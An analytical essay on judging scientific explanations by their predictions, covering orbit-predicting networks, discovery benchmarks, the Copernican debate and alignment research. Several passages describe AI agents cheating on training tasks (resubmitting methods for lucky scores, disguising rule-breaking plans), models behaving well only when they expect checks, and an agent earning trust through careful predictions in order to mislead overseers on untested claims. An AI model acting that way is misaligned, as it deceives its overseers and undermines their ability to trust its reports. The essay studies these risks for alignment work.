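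Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it that is intelligible to them, meaning that they can see the theory's typical consequences without an exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving molecules can see at once that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure. A program with billions of parameters might predict the pressure more accurately without giving anyone this ability.

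Having a separate forecaster read the explanation partly tests what de Regt describes. But a strong language model may be able to work through fifty pages of equations that no engineer could use. If the purpose is to help people, some forecasters should be people, and they should predict the direction and rough size of an effect without running code.

Heather Douglas gives prediction a more modest role in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009). She argues that explanations organise what we know in a way that helps us think of new predictions, and that testing those predictions protects us from explanations that are merely satisfying. Chen and colleagues found that the explanations people considered more plausible were no more precise, which suggests that this protection is needed. On Douglas's view, a low score is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but prediction and explanation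 are different things, so a high score does not show how much it explains.

### Networks that predict orbits

Planetary motion is a good place to compare these views, because a good predictor and a good explanation of it appeared separately. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which gave very accurate predictions. He could not derive the ellipses from a law of force. Newton later did, using a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

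F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would take the same step in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, which anyone who knows Newton's law and the state of the system can easily calculate. Its force predictions for our own solar system were poor. To find out what law its predictions followed, the researchers trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit them. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three of the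 five left out distance. When the researchers did the same with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

The odd formulas summarise the network's mistakes about force, so we shouldn't read them as laws it used to predict orbits. The extra training may also have failed to bring out something the network had learned. But if we had taken its accuracy at predicting orbits as a sign that it had found Newton's mechanics, we would have badly misjudged how it would do on a closely related task.

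Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves. About 90% or more of each network's top choices were legal. When they trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the network had learned enough about the board to predict moves and little more. Across several kinds of network, those that treated equivalent positions alike also did better when they had to learn something new about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

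Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates themselves and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors.

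They then varied how many past positions the network was given and measured how well its internal activity encoded the planet's ellipse and the force on it. With the last 100 positions, the quantities that define the ellipse could be read off almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. This makes sense because Newton's law determines the next position from the last two if the steps are short. The network given 100 positions had learned to fit a curve, as Kepler did, while the one given two had learned something closer to Newton's law.

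The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions because using many positions averages out the noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on ordinary orbits would have chosen the one that fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for this kind of understanding.

They also speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations. A simple test would be to push the planet off course. Soon after the push, most of the last 100 positions would belong to the old orbit, but two positions recorded since the push would be enough to calculate the next one. On Woodward's account, this intervention matters more than another thousand undisturbed orbits.

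Three facts limit what we can conclude from the Newtonian result. Every planet orbited the same sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on the sun's mass. The researchers also knew which quantities to look for. Finally, the network did not output a law, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that extracting one without human help would take another step.

### When agents submit both a prediction and an explanation

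Research agents do write down the laws they propose, and three benchmarks score these written explanations separately from the agents' predictions. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places agents in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion, where they can release particles and watch them move. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 partly solved problems from six sciences, including neuroscience and plasma physics. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) takes 44 known scientific relations and makes an altered version of each, so that an agent can't succeed just by remembering the textbook.

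| Benchmark | What the prediction score measures | What the explanation score measures | Who judges the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoverPhysics | Error in the paths of new particles | Match with a description of the true law, graded on a scale that people wrote | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| EurekaBench | Accuracy of the agent's program on test data | Share of 306 expert-approved questions that the mechanism can answer | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
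| SciGame | Error of the agent's formula on hidden inputs | Correct effects, a valid consequence and suitable limits | GPT-6 Astra |

In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error (0.002, against 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7), while Claude had the highest average explanation score (0.61, against 0.59 for GPT-5.5). Wiemann and colleagues present this as a sign that better prediction doesn't always come with better understanding, but the difference in explanation scores is well within the uncertainty. A clearer sign is that GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept improving.

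A run passed if its prediction error was below 10% and its explanation scored at least 0.9 out of 1. In the published totals, GPT-5.5 met the prediction threshold in 35 of 55 runs on the 11 public worlds, but met both thresholds in only about 24 of its 110 runs across all 22 worlds. By this rough count, at least 11 of the 35 accurate runs had explanations that scored below 0.9, even if all 24 passing runs were on public worlds. Some may have scored only slightly below, since 0.9 is a demanding standard.

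One published run shows a larger gap between prediction and explanation. Qwen3.5-397B was in a world where, according to the judge, gravity fades more slowly with distance than an ordinary force. The model submitted an inverse-square law. Its predictions for new particles were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.0005, but its explanation scored 5 out of 10. The wrong law gave nearly the same predictions as the right one wherever the benchmark tested it. Particles released much farther away might have exposed the difference.

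In EurekaBench, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both had a predictive accuracy of 47.4%, close to the 48.8% achieved by human scientists' solutions. But the mechanisms the agents proposed scored only 42.4% and 29.4%, respectively, on the insight questions, compared with 69.7% for the human ones. Experts who reviewed some of the runs saw curve fitting. In a task about how an animal zigzags while looking for food, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the output matched the target, then presented the fitted values as the mechanism.

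The comparison with people is probably somewhat unfair to the agents. Geng and colleagues drew many of the questions from what human scientists had learned about these problems, and agents got no credit for different insights. Agents also had only four hours per problem. When they showed Claude Fable 5.1 the questions in advance for two problems, insights contributed 32.5 and 15.8 percentage points more to its combined score, so part of the gap may reflect what agents try to do. The difference between the two agents with equal accuracy is more informative, because they faced the same questions under the same conditions.

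The insight score is harder to interpret because the judges could run their own experiments to work out what a mechanism implied. When they could not, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so almost half of its credit depended on consequences that a judge had to work out. A forecaster does something similar with an explanation, so "insight" here partly measures whether a capable reader can derive new conclusions. The experts also thought some of the judges' verdicts were too generous.

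SciGame shows the widest gap between predicting accurately and finding the true law. In the hardest version, agents chose their own experiments on altered textbook laws and had no list of candidate formulas. GPT-6 Astra's formula was within tolerance on all the hidden inputs in 95.0% of runs, but it was exactly right in only 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues report that strong models tended to fit the data with polynomials (sums of powers of the inputs), which can approximate almost any smooth curve over a limited range.

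Yet the judge gave these runs an average explanation score of 0.892. The judge was GPT-6 Astra itself, so it may have been lenient. But it was also instructed to accept empirical relations without requiring a mechanism, so an agent could score well by correctly saying which inputs raise the output, which ones lower it and where its formula applies. Whether these runs count as explanations depends on the standard. Woodward could accept a polynomial that correctly predicts the result of any change to the inputs within its range, though he would call it shallow. Kitcher would ask what else it helps to derive. The hidden inputs came from the permitted range, so the benchmark could not show how quickly the polynomials fail outside it.

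Explanation scores can also be high when predictions are poor. On altered versions of recently published relations, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.815 for its explanations but 0.060 for its predictions. It may have described the general effects correctly but got the quantities wrong. A reward based on the judge alone would have given such an agent most of the available credit.

### Enough interventions force a causal model

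If curve fitting works only within a range, then a model that merely fits curves should fail when tested over a wide enough range. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). In their theorem, an agent is told how its environment has changed and then makes a decision. If it makes the best decision after every change in a large family, an observer can work out the environment's causal structure from those decisions alone. The agent must therefore have learned that structure in some form.

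A small example shows how decisions can reveal what an agent knows. Suppose it has to choose between two training methods. Method A gains 4 points if the labels are noisy and nothing if they are clean, while method B always gains 1 point. We tell the agent that, with probability q, someone will clean the labels first. Let p be the chance that the labels are noisy if nobody cleans them. Then

expected gain from A = 4 × p × (1 − q)

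The agent should switch to B when this falls to 1. If we raise q gradually and the agent switches at 0.5, then 4 × p × 0.5 = 1, so p must be 0.5. We can therefore infer how likely the agent considers noisy labels, even though it never states this. We can also vary the changes we describe to find out which variables affect which others.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent's decision must affect only its own payoff, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The family of changes must include separate interventions on every variable that affects the payoff, as well as random mixtures of those interventions. Even then, the result holds for almost all environments of this kind. A nearly optimal agent still reveals an approximate causal model, which becomes more accurate as the agent's losses shrink.

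The variety of tests used to score an explanation therefore matters more than their number. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted a huge number of orbits, but nobody intervened on any of them, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that the network learned about forces. A typical set of ablations also has far too little variety. If a method has ten parts and each can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Removing one part at a time tests only ten of them besides the full method. Explanations that disagree about how the parts work together may make the same predictions on all ten tests.

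The theorem also applies to what an agent has learned rather than to the explanation it submits, so an agent that could predict all 1,024 versions might still submit a false explanation.

### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

More than one explanation may pass even a complete set of tests, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Vafa and colleagues mention a version familiar in machine learning, where many different models can do equally well on the same task. Researchers who try to explain the inner workings of neural networks have found that the problem persists under much closer inspection.

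In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check possible explanations exhaustively. They found that different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part allowed several interpretations of what its neurons were computing. Different algorithms also passed a test in which the researchers replaced values inside the network and checked whether the output changed as each algorithm implied.

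This is consistent with Richens and Everitt, whose theorem takes the variables as given and shows how to recover the causal relations between them. Méloux and colleagues don't fix the variables in advance. Their explanations can differ in which groups of neurons stand for which steps of an algorithm, so several can fit. The variables in an explanation of a training method aren't fixed in advance either. One explanation might refer to "label quality" and another to "example difficulty", and both terms could be defined to cover the same examples.

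How much this matters depends on what people want from the explanation. If two explanations predict the same result for every change an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. The choice matters when someone tries a new kind of change, such as applying the idea to a different method, because the explanations may then predict different results, which can be tested. Until then, they should get the same prediction score, and any reason to prefer one has to come from elsewhere, such as Kitcher's unification.

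### Copernicus and Ptolemy

When two theories predict about equally well, a training reward that favours whichever predicts slightly better today may eliminate the one that would have led to a better theory later. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes this objection in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, using the history of astronomy. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on results that a program can check.

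In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the planets move around the sun. Patel says that Copernicus's theory predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. It wasn't simpler either. In Ptolemy's theory, a planet moved around its circle at an uneven speed because it turned at a steady rate around a point away from the circle's centre. Copernicus disliked this device and needed extra small circles to replace it. A reward for accuracy, perhaps with a bonus for simplicity, would therefore have trained astronomers to keep the Earth at the centre. The work of Kepler and Newton showed how productive Copernicus's idea was, but only much later.

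Copernicus's theory compares slightly better with Ptolemy's than this account suggests. In the 1970s, the historian Owen Gingerich compared sixteenth-century tables of planetary positions with modern calculations. He found that tables based on Copernicus and on Ptolemy had errors of similar size, reaching several degrees for Mars. He also found no evidence that astronomers had kept adding circles to Ptolemy's system to improve it, since the medieval tables still used one for each planet. A reward for predicting positions would therefore have scored the two theories almost equally. This still supports Patel's main point, because the reward would have given no reason to develop the new theory.

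Patel himself notes that the backward motion of the planets was one reason to prefer Copernicus in 1543, and Worrall counts it as a genuine prediction of the Copernican system. A scorer could have given Copernicus credit for it by judging what each theory implied before anyone fitted it to the data, instead of how well the fitted version matched the tables.

The phases of Venus gave a sharper test. In Ptolemy's system as astronomers usually arranged it, Venus always stays between the Earth and the sun, so we should only see a crescent. If Venus circles the sun, it should also look nearly full when it is on the far side. Galileo saw this through his telescope in 1610. Suppose a forecaster reading Ptolemy would have given this result a 1% chance, and one reading Copernicus 95%. The observation then favours Copernicus by log2(95) = 6.6 bits, more than any comparison of position tables could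 have shown at the time.

It did not settle the matter, because the astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a third system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the Earth. As Patel points out, this system implies both the backward motion and the phases of Venus. To decide between Brahe's system and Copernicus's, astronomers needed evidence that the Earth moves.

Testing on a wider range of questions would have counted against Copernicus's theory. If the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Brahe had the best instruments of his time and saw no shift. Copernicus's defenders had to say that the stars were too far away for it to be seen, which was true but looked like an excuse. Friedrich Bessel first measured the shift in 1838. Patel uses this date to show how long a decisive test can take, though astronomers had direct evidence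 of the Earth's motion a century earlier. While looking for the shift, James Bradley found a different yearly movement of the stars, which he reported in 1729. It arises because the Earth is moving while their light arrives.

Rewarding a line of research over time would have helped more. Kepler worked within Copernicus's system, replaced its circles with ellipses and published new tables in 1627. He predicted that Mercury would pass in front of the sun in November 1631, and the astronomer Pierre Gassendi saw it do so, 88 years after Copernicus published his theory. Kepler's tables gave Mercury's position to within a fraction of a degree, while the older tables were wrong by several degrees. A scorer would also have had to decide how much credit to give Copernicus, whose own tables were no more accurate than before.

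The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging research programmes in roughly this way. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating if they only repair old failures. Patel replies that nobody can tell in advance which kind a programme is. In 1846, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unknown planet, and found Neptune almost exactly where they had calculated. They later used the same reasoning to explain the shift in Mercury's orbit by another unknown planet, Vulcan, which did not exist.

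Scoring can reward the prediction of Neptune and penalise that of Vulcan, but only after astronomers have searched for the planets. It also doesn't tell scientists how long to keep pursuing an explanation after a prediction fails. In 1815, William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 was clear evidence against him, and purer samples gave no better match. About a century later, chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom. Roughly 76% have a weight of 35 and 24% a weight of 37, which gives an average of 0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 = 35.48. A strict reward would have eliminated a largely correct idea because chemists had assumed, without realising it, that all atoms of an element have the same weight.

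Patel concludes that science needs individuals who stubbornly pursue their own ideas for decades, and that AI systems doing science will need the same variety. But his examples are among the largest changes in the history of science, and most explanations of training methods are more modest. The noise account of Adam led to a prediction that researchers could test with a few days of computing, and they did so within three years. Copernicus's theory took much longer to settle, so it is a poor guide to claims like this one.

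The objection is more serious for a training procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring explanation. In 1543, such a procedure would have chosen between Ptolemy and Copernicus on differences too small to mean anything. It would be safer to treat near-ties as ties, keep several explanations in use, and run the next experiments where their predictions differ. An agent could also receive part of its reward later, when an explanation it proposed leads to successful predictions by others. This would take more work than scoring each explanation once, and it would still favour ideas that lead to successful predictions before the scorer stops waiting.

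## Explanations whose most important predictions cannot be tested yet

Astronomers could wait until 1838 to see nearby stars shift. AI alignment researchers may not be able to wait, because they need to know whether a safety technique will work before anyone relies on it. Suppose a company trains a model to be honest and explains why the training works. The most important prediction is that the same training will work on a much more capable model, or in a rare situation where lying would be to the model's advantage. Nobody can test the training on the more capable model until that model exists, and by then the company may already depend on the technique.

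Rare conditions are hard to test even on current models. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding no failures. In a million conversations with users, the model would misbehave about a hundred times. An audit also leaves out any condition its designers didn't think of.

A reward for explanations therefore has to be based on predictions about current models in fairly common conditions. Anyone who uses an explanation in the cases that matter most has to trust it where it hasn't been tested.

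### Checking the work or checking its source

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research. He distinguished output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, we can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its equations or by looking into who wrote it and how. Most evaluation does some of both, but we rely more on what we know about the source when the work itself is harder to judge.

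For an AI system, process-focused evaluation largely means finding out how its behaviour carries over from work we can check to work we can't. Carlsmith describes physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. We could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that its skill extends to level 3. But a model that has learned to give answers that look right to people would also pass, because people can still tell right answers from wrong ones at level 2. So would a model that deliberately behaved well wherever it expected a check.

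Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they can measure whether a number goes up, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret results, but they can settle many disagreements with further experiments or proofs. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Arguments about how a future AI system might escape human control are often of this kind. Relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, however original the thinking behind it, because astronomers could check its predictions.

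He is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment research that resembles normal science, since scientists have a good record of reaching agreement. He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and forecasters often keep disagreeing. He suspects that researchers don't need major untestable conceptual advances to develop AI systems that safely match the best human alignment researchers. He assumes that the later step to superintelligence will require such advances.

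Scoring an explanation by its predictions is output-focused evaluation, and it covers only claims that experiments can test. The claim that a mechanism will persist in models far more capable than today's can't be tested until someone builds those models. If we believe the claim because the agent that made it has predicted correctly before, we are relying on process-focused evaluation. An agent could then earn our trust by predicting carefully when it expects a test, and use that trust to mislead us about claims it doesn't expect us to test.

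A prediction score also can't reveal what an explanation leaves out. In the debate over Carlsmith's argument, one critic gave an example from neuroscience. Some measurements suggest that cells take about 10 milliseconds to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, while another suggests 1 millisecond. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. The faster measurement probably shows how quickly the neurotransmitter leaves the gap between cells, not how quickly cells reabsorb it. Others can test this idea once someone proposes it, but an agent that never thought of it could still predict the result of every repetition. Likewise, an agent that overlooked a way for a safety technique to fail could have a perfect score.

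### Ten alignment failures

Some tests of whether a safety technique transfers are already possible. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is the August 2026 follow-up to Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users instead of holding to the truth. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

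The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third would score the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.4. Chen and colleagues report best scores from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with 82% for deception.

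The researchers then tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the original model had two billion parameters and the larger one, from the same family, was 4.5 times its size. In a separate behavioural audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, held conversations of up to five turns and rated the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10. The trained models were safer on almost every failure and conversation length.

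The researchers also excluded 39 of the 1,601 agent trajectories (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a plan that broke the rules. A monitor found these cases by reading the agents' records afterwards, so the 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor could recognise. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

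This is good evidence that the methods do more than raise benchmark scores, but only limited evidence about the cases that matter most. A model with nine billion parameters is still much less capable than the agents that designed its training. For some failures, the larger model also came from a different family, so size wasn't the only thing that changed. A better benchmark score also didn't always mean a better audit rating. On deception, the rating improved from 7.5 for the untrained model to 5.7 for the winning method, but a method from the middle of the leaderboard did better, at 5.4.

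In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model (158 against 156 on an index of capabilities). After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This setup is closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers, in which a weaker system has to make a stronger one safe. But the difference in capability was tiny, and the same audit was used both to guide the search and to measure the result.

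### What the explanations would have had to predict

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and why it should work. The system locked the paper until the result was in, so the explanation was fixed in advance, as a prediction score requires. A monitor checked that the paper matched the code, but the evaluator scored only the trained model, not the explanation.

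Such a score could have tested the agent's explanation of the best deception method. According to the agent, the small model had learned the relevant facts but contradicted them under pressure or when the prompt contained a false statement. The training included pairs of prompts that were identical except that, for example, one gave the capital of Australia as Canberra and the other as Sydney. The model learned to accept the true statement and correct the false one. The agent argued that this would make the model respond to truth, because nothing else distinguished the two prompts.

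However, the statements came from lists of only 50 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, currencies, languages and continents. The model might have learned to be careful about those topics, while the score improved because of some other part of the training. These tests could have separated the two accounts:

| Test | What the agent's explanation implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
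| Ablation: train without the true statements | The model starts contradicting true statements | It still accepts them |
| Transfer: use topics that aren't on the lists | It corrects false statements about equally often | It corrects them only on the listed topics |
| Failure condition: use facts the model has wrong | It rejects the truth and defends its mistake | It accepts the truth |

With such a small model, each test would take little more than another half-hour of training.

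The existing results do bear on one of the agent's claims, that the method would work "without a capability tax". The researchers used 200 prompts to measure how well the models followed instructions, and the score fell by roughly 10 to 12 points for deception and four other failures. The test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so the deception method passed. The drop may be partly noise, but a forecaster who relied on the agent's claim would probably have lost credit.

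The most valuable prediction would have been about when a method fails to transfer to other benchmarks. In one experiment, agents optimised for a single benchmark on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data a model reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, the methods that won on one benchmark brought almost no improvement on the others on average. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict, before running the experiment, how well such a method will generalise. An explanation that made this predictable would have had a large predictive gain.

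None of these tests covers the deception that most worries alignment researchers, in which a capable model lies for reasons of its own. The agent's explanation seems to imply that the method would do little about it, because the training concerns statements and pressure in the prompt. Researchers could look for an early sign of this by training a small model to lie about some topic without any prompting, and then applying the method. If the model kept lying, they would have found a condition under which the method fails.

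### How far a good record reaches

A long record of correct predictions can give too much confidence about an untested one. Suppose that one explanation of the deception method, on which the model has learned to respond to truth, gives it a 95% chance of working on a much stronger model. The rival explanation, on which it has learned a narrower habit, gives 20%. Both gave a 95% chance of success on every test so far, and we initially considered them equally likely. After a hundred tests they are still equally likely, so

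chance of working = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 57.5%

Simply projecting the record forward would give 95%. Suppose the method then passed a test that it had a 90% chance of passing under the truth explanation and a 30% chance under the narrow one. The truth explanation would then be three times as likely as the narrow one, and the chance of the method working on the stronger model would rise to 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 76%.

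This assumes that one of the two explanations is right and that the truth explanation implies 95%. Richens and Everitt's theorem can't justify that figure, because it covers only the family of changes an agent has handled well, and a much stronger model falls outside that family. Researchers can instead practise this step on existing models. They could use results from a model with two billion parameters to predict the effect on one with nine billion, then move up to 70 billion, and record how often the explanations' predictions hold at each step. This is most useful when behaviour changes gradually with size, and it would miss a change that appears only once a model can tell that it is being tested.

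### Choosing an explanation by plausibility and fit

When no available test separates two explanations, we have to choose by how plausible each was to begin with. The AI researcher Paul Christiano built a training proposal on this idea in 2020 and called it "learning the prior". *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) describes a simpler version.

Barnes uses the example of labelling photographs of dogs by breed. In the labelled photos, every husky is standing on snow, but in the new ones some are on grass. A neural network could learn that a husky is any dog in a photo whose lower half is white. This rule fits the labelled photos but fails for huskies on grass. People would prefer the explanation that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, because they know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on what it is standing on.

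The proposal is to search for the explanation z that maximises

log Prior(z) + sum over the labelled cases of log P(correct label | case, z)

Prior(z) is how probable people consider the explanation z before they see the data. P is the probability that people give to the correct label when they assume that z is true. People then use the winning explanation to label cases for which no answers exist. In Bayesian terms, this is the explanation they would consider most probable if they could take account of all the data.

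Suppose we have 50 labelled photos. With the wolf explanation, people give the correct label an average probability of 95%, because they sometimes confuse huskies with similar breeds. With the snow explanation they give it 99%. In bits, the scores are:

| Explanation | Plausibility | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a wolf | log2(1/10) = −3.3 | 50 × log2(0.95) = −3.7 | −7.0 |
| White lower half | log2(1/10,000) = −13.3 | 50 × log2(0.99) = −0.7 | −14.0 |

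The wolf explanation scores higher than the snow explanation because it is more plausible, although it fits less well. But plausibility counts only once, while the difference in fit grows with every photo, so the snow explanation would score higher from 168 photos onwards. We can address this by looking for a better version of the wolf explanation, such as one that also includes how huskies differ from similar breeds. That version would be slightly less plausible because it contains more claims, but it could fit as well as the snow explanation.

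People can't rate millions of explanations, so one model learns to imitate their judgments of plausibility and another learns to imitate the predictions they make with each explanation. Once the search has found the best-scoring explanation, people use it to label a sample of the new cases, and a model learns to label the rest as they would. These models are trained to match people, whether or not the people are right. A forecasting model therefore isn't rewarded for adding knowledge of its own or ignoring the explanation, and anything that improves the predictions has to be in the explanation. People, rather than a network, also make the step from the old cases to the new ones.

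For a safety technique, the labelled cases would be tests on current models, and the new cases would be stronger models or rare conditions. Scoring explanations by their predictions measures how well they fit the labelled cases. The proposal adds a judgment of how plausible each explanation is, which can distinguish between explanations that have passed the same tests.

### Explanations that people can't judge

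Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A later exposition, *notes on learning the prior*, treats Christiano's idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment.

One difficulty is the explanation's size. To compete with a neural network, it has to contain whatever the network has learned from its data, and Christiano expected it to be roughly as large as the network, which is more text than anyone could read. AI assistants might break it into parts, or debate what it implies while quoting short passages, so that a person has to judge only a little at a time. But claims that seem plausible separately can conflict when combined. Some knowledge may also be nearly impossible to put into words, such as what a network has learned about how proteins fold.

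Barnes therefore considers using a network with written labels as the explanation. One neuron might be labelled as a dog-ear detector and another as a husky detector. People could then run the network to make predictions, provided the labels are true. If someone labelled the snow detector as a husky detector, the network would do just as well on the old photos. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that ears, tail and fur had no effect on that detector, which would be much harder for a concept they didn't already understand.

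An explanation can also score well because its text contains the answers. In comments on Barnes's article, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that only people's judgment of plausibility stops the explanation from filling up with specific facts. In the extreme case, the explanation is a list of which breed each labelled photo shows, which would fit perfectly but be useless for new photos. If there are 100 possible breeds, someone who hasn't seen the photos should give each entry a probability of 1%, so a list of 50 would receive a penalty of 332 bits and lose easily. But someone who reads "photo 17 shows a husky" while looking at the photo may find it entirely plausible, and then the penalty is almost zero. People must therefore judge plausibility without knowing the data, which is difficult when specific results are scattered through a long and otherwise sensible text.

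The search also favours explanations that people overrate. It tries many texts and keeps those with the highest scores, so it will tend to find wording that makes a weak claim seem likely. The model that Lin and colleagues trained exploited its forecaster's errors in the same way. New experiments limited the damage there, but they can't help with predictions nobody can test.

Even when nobody is trying to persuade them, people may be poor judges of what is plausible. Ngo objected that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple statements, which he considers the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that scientists also depend on prior judgments, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data. Barnes added that no available prior is better than that of people with AI assistance. People who think a network's prior is better than their own can adopt it.

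That reply is more convincing for dogs than for advanced AI. People have seen many dogs on many kinds of ground, so their judgment adds information that the photos lack. They have no experience of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and alignment researchers disagree about how such systems will behave. If one expert considers an explanation a thousand times more plausible than another does, their scores for it differ by about 10 bits. Nearby tests can outweigh that difference if the rival explanations predict different results. If the explanations disagree only about stronger models, each expert's choice will depend on their initial judgment.
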